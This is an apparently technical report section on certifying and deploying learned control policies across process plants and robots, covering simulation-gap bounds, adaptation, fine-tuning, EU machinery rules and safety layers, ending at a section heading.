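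## Measuring the gap between a simulator and the new plant

For a linear model, the three-sigma bound from a plant test limits the difference between the model and plant B at each frequency. A learned policy usually comes with a nonlinear simulator, which has no single frequency response. An engineer can still start the simulator and the plant from the same state many times and record how far apart they end up. The bound on that distance is called the simulation gap.

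### Sampling the gap

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, describe a procedure that needs no equations for the plant:

1. Choose a range of plant states and inputs, and a fixed random way of drawing from it.
2. Bring the plant to a randomly drawn state, apply a randomly drawn input for one simulator time step, and record where the plant ends up.
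3. Start the simulator from the same state, apply the same input, and record where it ends up.
4. Measure the distance between the two results. Repeat this $N$ times and keep the largest distance, $\Lambda_N$.
5. Add a random disturbance of size up to $\Lambda_N$ to the simulator at every step.
6. Run the controller on the disturbed simulator in many random scenarios, score each run for safety, and keep the lowest score.

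For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the theorem behind step 4 gives

$$\Pr(\text{distance for a new sample}\le\Lambda_N)\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon\quad\text{with confidence at least}\quad 1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

To see why, take $\varepsilon=0.05$ and consider the distance that 95% of all possible samples stay below. $\Lambda_N$ is below this distance only if all $N$ samples are, which has probability $0.95^N$. For 90 samples, that probability is about 1%, so 90 samples give 95% coverage with 99% confidence. Coverage of 99.9% at the same confidence takes about 4,600 samples.

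These numbers are the same for a heated tank and a refinery, because the theorem doesn't depend on how many states the plant has or how the simulator works. It requires independent samples from one fixed distribution, and it covers only new samples from that distribution. The same formula applies to the safety scores in step 6. If the lowest score in 300 independent runs is acceptable, we can be 95% confident that at least 99% of such runs on the disturbed simulator are acceptable.

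### Tests on two robots

Akella and colleagues used the same simple model for the small wheeled robots of Georgia Tech's Robotarium and for a four-legged walking robot. The model has three states (two for position and one for heading) and two inputs (forward speed and turning rate). On the walking robot, an existing controller turned those inputs into leg movements, so the measured gap included that controller's errors.

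| | Wheeled robots | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Samples used to find the gap | 600 | 100 |
| Coverage of the gap, at 95% confidence | 99.5% | 97% |
| Simulated runs used for the safety score | 300 | 300 |
| Coverage of the safety score, at 95% confidence | 99% | 99% |
| Successful runs on the real robot | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |

The gap for the wheeled robots was 0.198. Akella and colleagues took 2,400 samples in all, and the distance was below the bound from the first 600 in at least 99.5% of them. In the final runs, the robots had to reach a goal past randomly placed obstacles, and the wheeled robots also had to avoid three moving ones. Neither controller needed tuning on the hardware. By the same formula, 40 successes out of 40 support a success rate of at least 93% at 95% confidence, while ten out of ten support only 74%. The hardware results are therefore consistent with the simulated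 99%, but also with a considerably worse controller.

Akella and colleagues tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot before finding one that passed. Each attempt is another chance for a poor controller to pass by luck. An engineer who tries ten controllers can keep the overall confidence at 95% by running each one about 530 times instead of 300.

The gap is hard to interpret because it combines metres and radians in one number. In one step of 0.033 seconds, the modelled wheeled robot moves at most 7 mm and turns at most 0.1 radians. The disturbance added to the simulator can be larger than either. On a process plant, the number would combine degrees, bars and tonnes per hour, and the choice of units would determine which error dominated. Keeping a separate maximum for each measurement avoids this.

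### From single steps to whole runs

With a coverage of 95% per step, about 50 steps in a run of 1,000 can exceed the bound, and the theorem doesn't limit by how much. If the steps were independent, a run would practically never stay within the bound at every step. At 99.9% per step, only 37% of runs would. To be 99% sure that all 1,000 steps stay within the bound, without assuming independence, the engineer needs a coverage of 99.999% per step, which takes about 460,000 samples.

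An engineer could count a whole run as one sample and record the largest discrepancy in it. Ninety runs would then give 95% coverage per run. But the policy would have to control plant B during those runs, which the method is meant to avoid.

The random disturbance in step 5 can greatly understate the effect of an error that has the same sign every minute. Suppose the simulator has plant A's gain of 2 and the real tank has a gain of 4, ignoring the delay for simplicity. With valve movements of up to 5%, their temperatures differ by at most 0.95 °C after one minute, so a large sample gives a gap close to 0.95 °C. If the valve is then held open by 5%, the error builds up until the simulator has warmed by 10 °C and the real tank by 20 °C. Random disturbances of up to 0.95 °C mostly cancel, so the disturbed simulator stays around 10 °C, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 °C, and almost never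 comes near the real tank's temperature.

The theorem guarantees only that each single step of the real tank lies within the range that the disturbed simulator allows. Akella and colleagues argue that a controller with a high probability of safety on the disturbed simulator should therefore likely be safe on the hardware, but they don't prove this. The engineer can close much of this gap by also testing disturbances that stay at their worst value. In the tank example, a constant disturbance of +0.95 °C per minute reproduces the full error of 10 °C.

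### Where the policy takes the plant

The theorem's 95% coverage is an average over the sampling distribution, and a policy doesn't visit states in those proportions. Suppose 1% of the samples come from states where the valve is nearly open and its response is steep. A policy rewarded for throughput may spend most of its time in those states. The bound could then be too small at nearly every step of the run, even though the 95% average still held. If the policy leaves the sampled range, the theorem no longer applies.

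Sampling widely, including near the limits, would help, but on a running process plant it can spoil the product. Akella and colleagues sent each robot to a random position and then held a random command for a second or two, which also made successive samples nearly independent. The equivalent on a process plant is to hold valves at random openings from random starting conditions. If plant B's product spoils at 3 °C above the set-point, and every possible sample must stay within that limit however long it is held, an engineer can move the valve up by only 0.75%. The gap would then be measured only for small movements, although the policy's response to a large disturbance most needs checking.

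Collecting independent samples also takes time, because readings taken a minute apart on a slow plant are almost the same. At one sample per two-hour settling time, 90 samples on the Ras Tanura crude unit would take seven and a half days, longer than the unit's whole plant test, and 4,600 would take more than a year.

The procedure also assumes that the engineer can start the simulator in the plant's exact state. Akella and colleagues could read each robot's position and heading directly. In a distillation column, the composition on most trays is unmeasured, so the engineer has to estimate it, and the estimation error becomes part of the measured gap.

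### A gap that varies with the state

A single bound on the gap has to be large enough for the worst part of the range, so it is larger than necessary everywhere else. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, replace it with functions of the state and the input, one for each state variable. They compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator that includes random effects such as sensor noise.

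The method lays a grid over the chosen range so that every state is within a distance $r$ of a grid point. At each point, and for each of a finite set of inputs, it runs the detailed simulator many times and averages the results. It then fits a function $g_i$ that lies above the average gap at every grid point. The bound for state variable $i$ is

$$\gamma_i(x,u)=g_i(x,u)+L_i\,r+\delta_i$$

The term $L_i r$ covers the states between grid points, and $L_i$ limits how quickly the model, the simulator's average and the fitted function can change. $\delta_i$ allows for the error from averaging finitely many runs. Because the grid covers the whole range, the bound doesn't depend on how often a policy visits each part of it. The design method treats the gap as a disturbance that can take any value within the bound, so it also allows for errors that keep the same sign.

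Sangeerth and colleagues tested this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. A controller designed with an earlier version of the method, which ignored randomness, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point, while the controller designed with the new bound hit none. On a simulated pendulum, the speed left its permitted range under the old controller but stayed inside it on average over 1,000 runs under the new one.

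But the guarantee covers only the average. A tank that finishes 4 °C too hot in half its runs and 4 °C too cold in the other half is on target on average, even though every hot run spoils the product. The TurtleBot didn't hit an obstacle in any run, but the theorem didn't guarantee that result.

Sangeerth and colleagues report a guarantee with 95.95% probability for the TurtleBot, but their formula gives about 57% with the variance bounds, error allowances and number of runs they list. The variance bounds and the limits $L_i$ are estimated from data. The bound is also loose, because it allows a position error of about 0.11 m in a step during which the robot moves at most 0.01 m.

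Neither experiment involved hardware, and the method would be hard to apply to a real plant. A grid with ten values per variable has 1,000 points for three variables and ten billion for ten, and each point needs many repeated runs for every input. Simulated runs can be split among computers, but runs on Plant B would have to be done one at a time, including those at extreme combinations of values that its operators avoid.

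### Transfer through an inner loop

A bound on a whole run is possible when a policy sends set-points to existing PID loops. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) considers a policy trained on a simplified model in which every set-point takes effect at once. On the real plant, an inner controller needs time to reach each one. For the tank, the inner loop could control the steam flow while the policy chooses the flow set-point from the temperature.

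Suppose that the policy stays safe throughout a run on the simplified model with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. On the full plant, the theorem gives

$$\Pr(\text{safe for the whole run})\;\ge\;1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D)$$

The inner loop's tracking error starts at $e_0$. At each step, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the previous error remains, and moving the set-point adds at most $\beta$ times the size of the move. $D$ bounds the expected total set-point movement during the run. $L$ measures how strongly an error in the inner variable changes the probabilities of what happens next in the rest of the plant.

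In an example with $\delta=0.025$, $L=0.002$ per unit of steam flow, $D=20$ units and no initial error, a flow loop that removes half of its error at each step has $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, and the formula guarantees safety with a probability of 93.5%. If plant B has the same policy and tank but a sluggish flow loop that removes only a tenth of its error at each step, $\alpha=\beta=0.9$ and the guarantee drops to 61.5%. An engineer can measure $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with a few set-point changes on the flow loop, which is much easier than sampling the whole plant.

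The guarantee weakens over long runs because $D$ keeps growing as long as the policy moves the set-point. With ten times as much movement, even the faster loop's guarantee falls to 57.5%, so the bound is more useful for a batch that lasts a few hours than for a column that runs for a year.

The assumptions also exclude some common differences between plants. Once the inner variable reaches the value set by the policy, the rest of the plant must behave exactly as the simplified model does. A larger steam valve is allowed, since the flow loop can compensate for it, but a thermometer further down the pipe isn't. The tracking error must also decay to zero when the set-point is constant. A sticking valve that always stops slightly short of its target violates this condition.

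Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated quadrotor whose policy chose a pitch angle to reach a goal on the edge of the permitted region. They varied the speed and damping of the inner loop that controlled the pitch, with 100 starting points for each setting. The quadrotor left the permitted region only with slow, poorly damped inner loops, and the same settings had the largest tracking errors. This supports the trend in the formula, but Rabiei and colleagues didn't calculate the guaranteed probability for any of the loops. They also trained the policy with a limit on the share of time spent outside the permitted region, while the theorem requires a stricter limit on the expected number of unsafe steps.

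### Training on randomised simulators

Another response to simulator error is to train the policy on many simulators, a technique called domain randomisation. Before each training run, the program draws new values for properties such as gain, delay and sensor noise. A policy that does well only at a gain of 2 scores badly overall, so training favours behaviour that works across the range. The resulting policy usually tolerates differences between plants better than one trained for a single plant, and is often more cautious.

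This tolerance doesn't guarantee that the policy will work on plant B. Training usually rewards the average score, and a policy can have a good average while failing on a few combinations of high gain and long delay. Plant B may have one of those combinations. If the finished policy runs on 300 freshly drawn simulators without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that it works on at least 99% of simulators drawn the same way. That bound doesn't cover plant B, which is one particular plant and not a draw from that distribution. Randomisation also varies only what the simulator contains. Xu and Tran's simple pendulum model left out friction, and randomising its mass or length would not have added it.

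### When a simulated improvement survives the move

*Amortized Feedback Planning* gives an inequality that requires a simulated saving to exceed the sum of the model errors for the policy and the incumbent, which makes small improvements hard to certify. In the paper's simulated thrust-control task, refining a policy lowered its cost by 2.47% under one cost function and 3.20% under another. To guarantee a gain of that size from the model alone, the two errors would have to total less than about 3% of the cost. The experiments measure costs directly on the simulated plant and don't bound these errors.

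Differences between simulators can easily be larger than that. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared controllers on a fast simulator and then, without retraining, on a more detailed one. One task was to control eight motorway on-ramps to let through as many vehicles as possible. The other was to run solar panels, a battery, car chargers and air conditioning as a single power plant at the lowest cost. The table gives the loss of throughput or the increase in cost on the detailed simulator.

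| Controller | On-ramps | Power plant |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional (simple feedback for the ramps, MPC for the power plant) | 4.31% | 6.94% |
| Reinforcement learning, direct control | 10.09% | 11.94% |
| Reinforcement learning, choosing modes for conventional controllers | 5.35% | 9.23% |
| Language models without task training, choosing modes | 5.84–6.39% | 7.62–8.38% |
| Language model trained by He and colleagues, choosing modes | 3.82% | 5.62% |

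He and colleagues suggest that the conventional controllers lost little performance because they calculate each action from current measurements and have little to overfit. Only He and colleagues' own trained model lost less. Part of every drop comes from the harder task, since the detailed simulators add effects such as lane changes and power losses that no controller can avoid.

On the ramps, direct reinforcement learning had the best result on the fast simulator, with about 1,140 more vehicles per run than simple feedback. The fast simulator overestimated its throughput by 1,760 vehicles and that of simple feedback by 703. These errors add up to 2,463, more than the advantage, so the inequality didn't guarantee an improvement on the detailed simulator, where the advantage shrank to 86 vehicles. The policy's ramp queues were also 52% longer than those of simple feedback, which the throughput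 figure doesn't reflect.

The trained language model failed the same check because its advantage on the fast simulator, 991 vehicles, was smaller than the errors, which totalled 1,364. Yet its advantage on the detailed simulator was 1,033. The inequality allows for the worst case, in which the fast simulator overestimates the new policy and underestimates the incumbent. Here it overestimated both by similar amounts, so the errors nearly cancelled.

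These figures come from simulators only. For the ramps, He and colleagues fitted the fast traffic model to data from the detailed one and adjusted the ramp controllers' thresholds to match, so they caution against treating the result as transfer to an unknown system. The power plant needed no such fitting, and there both reinforcement learning policies lost more performance in the transfer than MPC did. The policy that chose modes still had a lower cost than MPC on the detailed simulator, but its plans ran into the network's limits more often. The simulator cut back 528 kWh of the policy's planned power per run, compared with 412 kWh for MPC. The fast simulator had no network limits, so training on it did not teach the policy to avoid them.

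## Controllers that adjust themselves to the new plant

Measuring the simulation gap shows how wrong a simulator might be about plant B, but it doesn't change the policy. A controller can also correct some of the mismatch while it runs. An engineer can add an integral term to a finished policy, use a policy trained to adapt from its recent measurements, or continue training the policy on plant B.

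### Adding an integral term

Suppose a policy has learned on plant A that a 10 °C rise takes 5% more valve opening, and that it should correct any error by 0.5% per °C. On plant A, this brings the tank exactly to its set-point. On plant B, which has twice the gain, the temperature settles 3.3 °C too high, even with the policy closing the valve by 1.7% to correct the error. The correction never grows, so the error remains.

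An integral term can remove this offset. With a setting of 0.05% per °C per minute, its contribution on plant B settles at −2.5%, and the error disappears. The policy's own correction and the integral term together act like a PI controller with an integral time of 10 minutes, so the earlier formula applies. The loop gain times the delay is 0.4, well below the limit of 1.57.

However, integral action doesn't stabilize an unstable loop. The PI controller that failed on plant B in the first example had an integral term.

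*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* tests such a term on a plasma that drifts up or down unless the controller keeps adjusting a coil voltage. The policy receives the plasma's height and chooses the voltage. The researchers trained it on a plant model reconstructed from one discharge, then ran it on a model reconstructed from another. The task was to move the plasma up by 50 mm and back within 250 ms. They compared the policy with a PID controller and with a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which engineers calculate from a simplified plant model.

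| Controller | Settling time (ms) | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Typical voltage (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 | 6.67 | 35.7 |
| LQR | never settled | 96.07 | 37.7 |
| LQR with added integral term | 79 | 9.20 | 36.8 |
| Policy | 10 | 14.14 | 24.4 |
| Policy with added integral term | 19 | 3.06 | 30.3 |

The time-weighted error counts later errors more heavily, so a lasting offset raises it a lot. The integral term cut this error by 78% for the policy and by 90% for the LQR. The settling times are less informative because they only record when the error first stays within 5 mm for 20 ms, with scoring starting at 10 ms. The policy on its own met this criterion immediately, yet its time-weighted error was twice that of PID.

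The simulation on four reconstructed plants, mentioned earlier, used the policy with its integral term. The time-weighted error stayed between 2.0 and 3.1 on every plant, but the peak error ranged from 6 to 48 mm.

The policy then took over control of the real EXL-50U in more than ten discharges and kept the plasma stable in each takeover window. For seven of them, the researchers compared the last 100 ms under PID with the first 100 ms under the policy. The average error was typically 1 to 5 mm for both, and the policy used less voltage every time. PID always ran first, so changes in the plasma during the discharge may explain part of the difference. It's also unclear how much the integral term contributed, because the hardware results are labeled as the policy without it, while the discussion refers to the integral compensation "used here".

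In one discharge, the policy stayed in control while the plasma current ramped down. The plasma drifted from its target and its oscillations grew. The researchers attribute this to model-plant mismatch. They expect that an integral term alone will not fix it and that they will need something like more robust training or a plant model that updates during the discharge.

Adding an integral term does not change the policy's weights, so evidence about the network still applies. But it does change the control loop, so the engineer has to repeat the stability tests with the term switched on. The term also needs a rule that stops it accumulating when the valve reaches its limit. Otherwise it keeps growing without affecting the valve, and the temperature overshoots once the valve can move again.

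### Adapting from recent history

A policy with memory can infer how its plant responds. If the valve opened by 1% and the temperature later rose by 4 °C, the gain is 4, and the next correction should be half as large as on plant A. A recurrent neural network can store this information in its hidden state, a set of numbers that it updates at every step using fixed weights.

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained such a network to fly quadrotors. They generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different masses, sizes, motors and thrust, and trained a separate "teacher" policy for each. They then trained a single "student" network to imitate each teacher on its own quadrotor. The student didn't receive the quadrotor's physical properties, so it had to infer what it needed from the flight.

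The student has 2,084 parameters and a hidden state of 16 numbers. A linear function of the hidden state accounted for 95% of the variation in thrust-to-weight ratio among the simulated quadrotors. This is good evidence that the hidden state holds information about the quadrotor itself, not just its recent path.

Eschmann and colleagues flew the student on ten real quadrotors without retraining it. The lightest weighed 32 g and the heaviest 2.4 kg, including a load of water bottles. On a fast figure-eight course, the typical tracking error was between 0.17 and 0.29 m. For one of the ten models, a dedicated policy from earlier work had an error of 0.17 m, compared with 0.19 m for the student. The student also flew a quadrotor with both two-blade and three-blade propellers, a combination not included in its training.

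The student had trouble with delays, however. Some of the quadrotors bobbed slowly up and down. Their velocity readings came directly from a motion-capture system, and Eschmann and colleagues suspect that the readings arrived late. Delaying the velocity by 10 to 30 ms in simulation produced the same bobbing. The student uses changes in velocity to judge the effect of its own actions, so a late reading can upset the adaptation as well as the control. They also found that delays and other quirks of the flight software mattered much more than errors in the craft's physical parameters. Delays could cause similar trouble on plant B, whose thermometer is further down the pipe.

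The student was also less accurate outside its training range, in which the simulated quadrotors had thrust-to-weight ratios of up to 5. In a different simulator, on a craft with a ratio of about 12, it stayed stable but flew with a substantial height error. When Eschmann and colleagues limited that craft's ratio to 5, tracking was excellent again.

Adaptation would be slower on a process plant. A quadrotor responds to its motors within a fraction of a second, while plant B's thermometer shows nothing for the first 2 minutes after a valve movement and only 63% of the effect after 12. A policy could make several bad moves before it had enough information to correct itself. If a column runs steadily for weeks, the lack of excitation also leaves the memory with almost no information about the gain. Eschmann and colleagues trained the student on 5-second sequences and flew it for several minutes,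 until the batteries ran out, with no sign of deterioration. Those flights were too short to show whether a memory would remain reliable over months of quiet operation.

Because the weights are fixed, an engineer can test the same network on thousands of simulated plants before running it on plant B. But its actions depend on past measurements as well as current ones, so the tests have to vary the history too. They should include a tank that runs undisturbed for a month before a crew fits a larger valve, and a restart with an empty memory in the middle of a disturbance. Eschmann and colleagues tested such a restart by switching the student on in mid-air at 4.5 m/s, and it recovered.

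### Retraining on the new plant

Fine-tuning changes a controller's weights. Besides pre-training in simulation, Lin and colleagues suggest that process engineers could start a policy from records of an existing controller, or train it on several operating modes so that it adapts faster to a new mode. They present these as research directions and describe no case in which engineers moved trained weights from one physical process unit to another. A wider search found no such case in the process industry.

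The closest examples come from buildings, where a bad decision usually makes people uncomfortable rather than ruining a batch of product. But *Building2Building* (2026) reports that policies trained in one building rarely transfer to others. Coraci, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable approach for real-world implementation of deep reinforcement learning controllers*, moved a policy between two real offices of about 22 m² each in the same Swiss building. The policy controlled a valve that sends warm water through pipes in the concrete ceiling. The second office had a different façade and ventilation, and a comfort range of 23 to 25 °C instead of 21 to 23 °C. The policy's temperature inputs were distances from the limits of the comfort range, so the new range didn't require a new policy.

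The policy trained in a simulator of the first office, then ran and continued learning in the real one for nine days in March 2024. Coraci and colleagues copied its weights to the second office and added 14 days of records from that office's existing rule-based controller to the training data. The policy then controlled the second office from 3 to 26 April and was updated daily. To avoid overwriting what it had learned, they halved the learning rate and reduced exploration (trying actions other than the one the policy currently rates best).

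| Controller in the second office | Heating energy (kWh per day) | Temperature violation (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred policy | 2.81 | 0.247 |
| Same algorithm, no transferred weights | 3.94 | 0.572 |
| PI controller, set-point 23 °C | 2.98 | 0.385 |
| PI controller, set-point 23.5 °C | 3.67 | 0.347 |
| Existing rule-based controller | 3.55 | 0.371 |

The transferred policy did best on both measures, but it was the only controller that ran in the real office. For the table, Coraci and colleagues replayed its actions in a simulator and ran the other controllers there. In the second half of April, the simulator's energy use was off by 9.6% and its temperature was typically off by 0.92 °C, in an office with a comfort range only 2 °C wide. The 6% saving over the better PI controller could easily be a simulator error. The 21% saving over the existing controller is more convincing, although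 the weather was so mild that the heating stayed off for five days in a row.

The second row suggests that the copied weights helped. We can't tell whether the further learning helped too, because the comparison doesn't include an unchanged copy of the first office's policy. That copy is needed because fine-tuning doesn't always help. *Very Exciting* (2026), which covers predictive models of buildings, cites a study in which simple fine-tuning didn't necessarily make a model more accurate than leaving it alone. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a simulator of one home and then ran it in that home without fine-tuning. It kept the rooms within their comfort limits.

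Learning on the real plant is also risky because the policy has to explore. Genkin and McArthur (2023), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Minimize Reinforcement Learning Risks in Energy Optimization*, describe the early actions of an untrained policy as largely random. On emulated buildings, starting with knowledge from a similar building shortened this early period by a factor of up to 6.2. *Surrogate Empowered Sim2Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning for ORC Superheat Control* (2023), a study of a waste-heat recovery process, recommends exploring less during fine-tuning than during pre-training, so that the policy stays close to the actions it has already learned. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, list safe starting behaviour among the main problems of their field trial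 in a house, though they estimate that reinforcement learning would take about a third less engineering effort than MPC in the next house.

### How adaptation can make a stable loop unstable

An adjustment rule can look sensible and still ruin a working controller. Suppose an engineer lets the heated tank's controller gain rise for as long as there is an error:

$$\frac{dK_c}{dt}=0.01\,e^2$$

Time is in minutes. Plant A has a delay of 1 minute, and its loop becomes unstable when $K_c$ exceeds 7.85. Without the delay, every positive gain would be stable, and the rule would raise the gain until the error was gone. If the thermometer has rapid noise of about 0.2 °C, the average of $e^2$ is at least 0.04 even when the tank is exactly at its set-point, so the gain rises by at least 0.0004 per minute. Starting from 2.5, it passes 7.85 within about nine days. The loop would still be stable at the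 end of a three-day acceptance test with a steady tank.

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that adaptive controllers can become unstable when the plant has dynamics missing from the designer's model. Theorists had proved several of these controllers stable by assuming that the plant had the same structure as the model. In the best-known example, the model had a single time constant of 1 second, while the simulated plant also had two lags of roughly a fifteenth of a second each. These lags make the plant unstable at feedback gains above 17, although the model is stable at any gain. With a constant set-point and an oscillating disturbance in the measurement, the adaptive rule kept raising the gain until the loop became unstable.

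A lack of excitation made this possible. A constant set-point reveals only the plant's steady gain, which is enough to determine one controller setting, but the rule was adjusting two. The settings could therefore drift together while the average output stayed close to its target.

Control theorists responded by changing the adaptation rules. A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is no larger than the noise. On the tank, ignoring errors below 0.6 °C would stop nearly all the drift. A leak slowly pulls each setting back towards a trusted value, and a hard limit keeps it within a fixed range. Theorists also learned to adapt only when the plant is moving enough to provide information, and only at frequencies where the model is accurate.

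Fine-tuning a neural network at steady state involves similar risks. The network has thousands of adjustable weights, and measurements from a tank at its set-point leave most undetermined. Coraci and colleagues' changes slow any drift, but a lower learning rate doesn't limit how far the weights can eventually move.

### Accepting a controller that will change

If a policy keeps learning after its acceptance test, the test result applies only to an earlier version of the controller. One remedy is to limit what can change. A single gain is easy to cap, but the cap must be calculated for the plant where the controller will run. A cap of 5 on the tank's controller gain is safe on plant A, where loop gain times delay would be 1. On plant B, the same cap would allow a product of 4, far above the stability limit of 1.57. Plant B needs a cap below 1.96, and a cap of 1 would leave a reasonable margin.

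It's more useful to restrict where the learning part connects to the plant than to limit thousands of individual weights, because an engineer could infer little about the policy's behaviour from weight limits. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, distinguish policies that move the actuators directly from those that only tune a PID controller or choose its set-points. A tuner or set-point policy has a few outputs that an engineer can bound. Another option is to freeze the policy from plant A and let a second network add a correction of at most 1% of valve travel. The engineer can then treat the correction as an extra disturbance of known size, whatever the second network learns. On plant B, that disturbance could change the temperature by up to 4 °C, so a product that spoils at 3 °C above the set-point would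 probably need a tighter limit. The heating and cooling controller in *From Data to Valves* (2026) learns every night, with a fixed safety envelope around its actions and a training method that anchors it to its earlier behaviour.

A second remedy is to let the policy learn for a set period, freeze it and test it again. Test results that describe plant B itself remain valid, but the engineer has to repeat everything that depended on the policy's weights, including the simulations, any stability certificate and the comparison with the incumbent. Testing every version thoroughly isn't practical when the policy updates daily, as in the Swiss office. Repeated testing also needs statistical methods designed for a sequence of updated policies. A frozen policy won't adapt to later changes in the plant, so someone has to watch for drift and decide when to retrain.

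The third remedy is to test the adaptation rule itself. In each simulated run, the policy from plant A starts on a newly drawn plant and adapts for a month, and the engineer checks whether the plant stayed within its limits throughout. As with randomised simulators, 300 independent runs without a failure support a success rate of at least 99%, at 95% confidence. This test especially suits a network like the quadrotor student, because its adaptation rule is part of the fixed weights. The difficulty is choosing the simulated plants. The runs need realistic delays and noise, and long stretches in which nothing happens, because the tank's rising gain would pass a thousand tests on simulators without a delay and most short tests on simulators without noise.

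For a plant where failure is expensive, it seems easiest to defend letting the controller learn briefly within tight limits, then freezing and retesting it. The limits protect the plant during learning, and the final tests apply to the controller that will run. Continuous learning is harder to justify because its limits must be adequate for every policy it could produce.

### Self-evolving safety functions in European law

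The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery puts some learning systems in a higher-risk category. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, third-party assessment is compulsory for safety components that use machine learning to ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and for machinery with such systems built in. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to Hansato's guide for importers, *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026).

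A learned policy could fall into this category if the operator relies on it for a safety function, such as keeping a temperature below a dangerous level. If a separate, fixed switch cuts off the heat at that level, the switch provides the safety function, and the policy doesn't fall into this category merely because it controls the machine. The regulation covers machinery and related products, so operators of many process plants will also need to check other rules.

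It is also unclear what counts as "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition. A policy that retrains every night seems to qualify, but a network with frozen weights and a changing memory is harder to classify.

More detailed requirements may take some time. Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that amendments in May 2026 removed machinery from the high-risk rules that apply directly under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the machinery regulation instead.

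## Operating limits, interlocks and fallback control

Engineers can put several layers of protection around a learned policy. The innermost layer limits the policy's actions. Further out are checks on the predicted effects of each action, a fallback controller, alarms for the operator and, outermost, an independent safety system such as a fixed switch that cuts off the heat. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that a policy needs safeguards because process plants typically require limits to hold at every time step, during and after training, and standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee this in either phase.

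### Limits on the valve

The simplest layer is a clamp, which needs no plant model. If the policy outputs an 8% increase in valve opening and the limit is 5%, the valve opens by only 5%.

The effect of a valve limit on the temperature depends on the plant. A limit of ±5% around the normal opening keeps the heated tank's steady temperature within 10 °C of the set-point on plant A, but only within 20 °C on plant B. The engineer has to halve the limit to get the same protection on plant B. These figures cover only the heat from the valve, not the effect of a cold inflow.

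A ±0.75% clamp, tight enough to stop plant B's valve from spoiling the product, also prevents the controller from making up for an inflow that cools the tank by more than 3 °C.

A rate clamp limits how far the valve can move per minute. This gives the outer layers more time to act, but doesn't change the temperatures the system can eventually reach. The clamp also slows large corrections, which affects the loop much as extra delay does. Training without the clamp doesn't prepare a policy for this effect, so the engineer should simulate the policy and clamp together.

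### Limits on predicted temperatures: the chiller plants

Temperature limits are harder to enforce because someone has to predict what each action will do. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane did this at two working sites. One was a university chiller plant, which cools water for several campus buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

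Every five minutes, the learned controller chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers running. It generated up to 100,000 combinations and left out any that broke one of 59 action constraints, which guaranteed that it never sent a forbidden combination.

Another 24 constraints applied to later sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water supply. Ten neural networks predicted the highest or lowest reading over the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit $u$, the program kept an action $a$ only if

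$$\mu(a)+\alpha\,\sigma(a)\le u$$

Here $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction and $\sigma$ is how much they disagree. Luo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. If the limit is 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.6 °F, a disagreement of 0.3 °F brings the total to 44.9 °F and the action passes. A disagreement of 0.6 °F brings it to 45.2 °F, and the program discards the action. The program usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of cases it tried a promising but less certain action.

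Luo and colleagues point out that these 24 constraints hold only if the predictions are right. Early versions of the networks made errors that ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal. The existing controller had rarely varied its settings, so the networks learned to predict from the plant's state alone, not from the actions. A filter that uses such predictions either passes every action or rejects every action. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the result with what cooling engineers expected. As part of the fix, they trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although the existing controller had supplied about ten times as much.

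Each live test lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days so that both faced similar weather and demand. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It stayed within the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as Trane's controller did.

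The savings could be larger on a typical plant, because engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the tests. But the tests fell between the hot and cold seasons, and the savings shrank when the weather was hot and the load high. The savings over a full year might therefore be different.

The team used the same algorithm at both sites but trained the networks on each site's own data and retrained them daily, without transferring weights from the first site to the second. Luo and colleagues list transfer learning as future work. The team did reuse a checklist of data faults from the first site, which made checking the second site's data much quicker.

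One learned behaviour shows why copying the weights would have been risky. A sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where a 45 °F limit applied. The controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still meet the limit. At a site with accurate sensors, the same networks could predict 45 °F when the water would actually be 47 °F, and the filter would allow the action.

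### Filters that plan a way out

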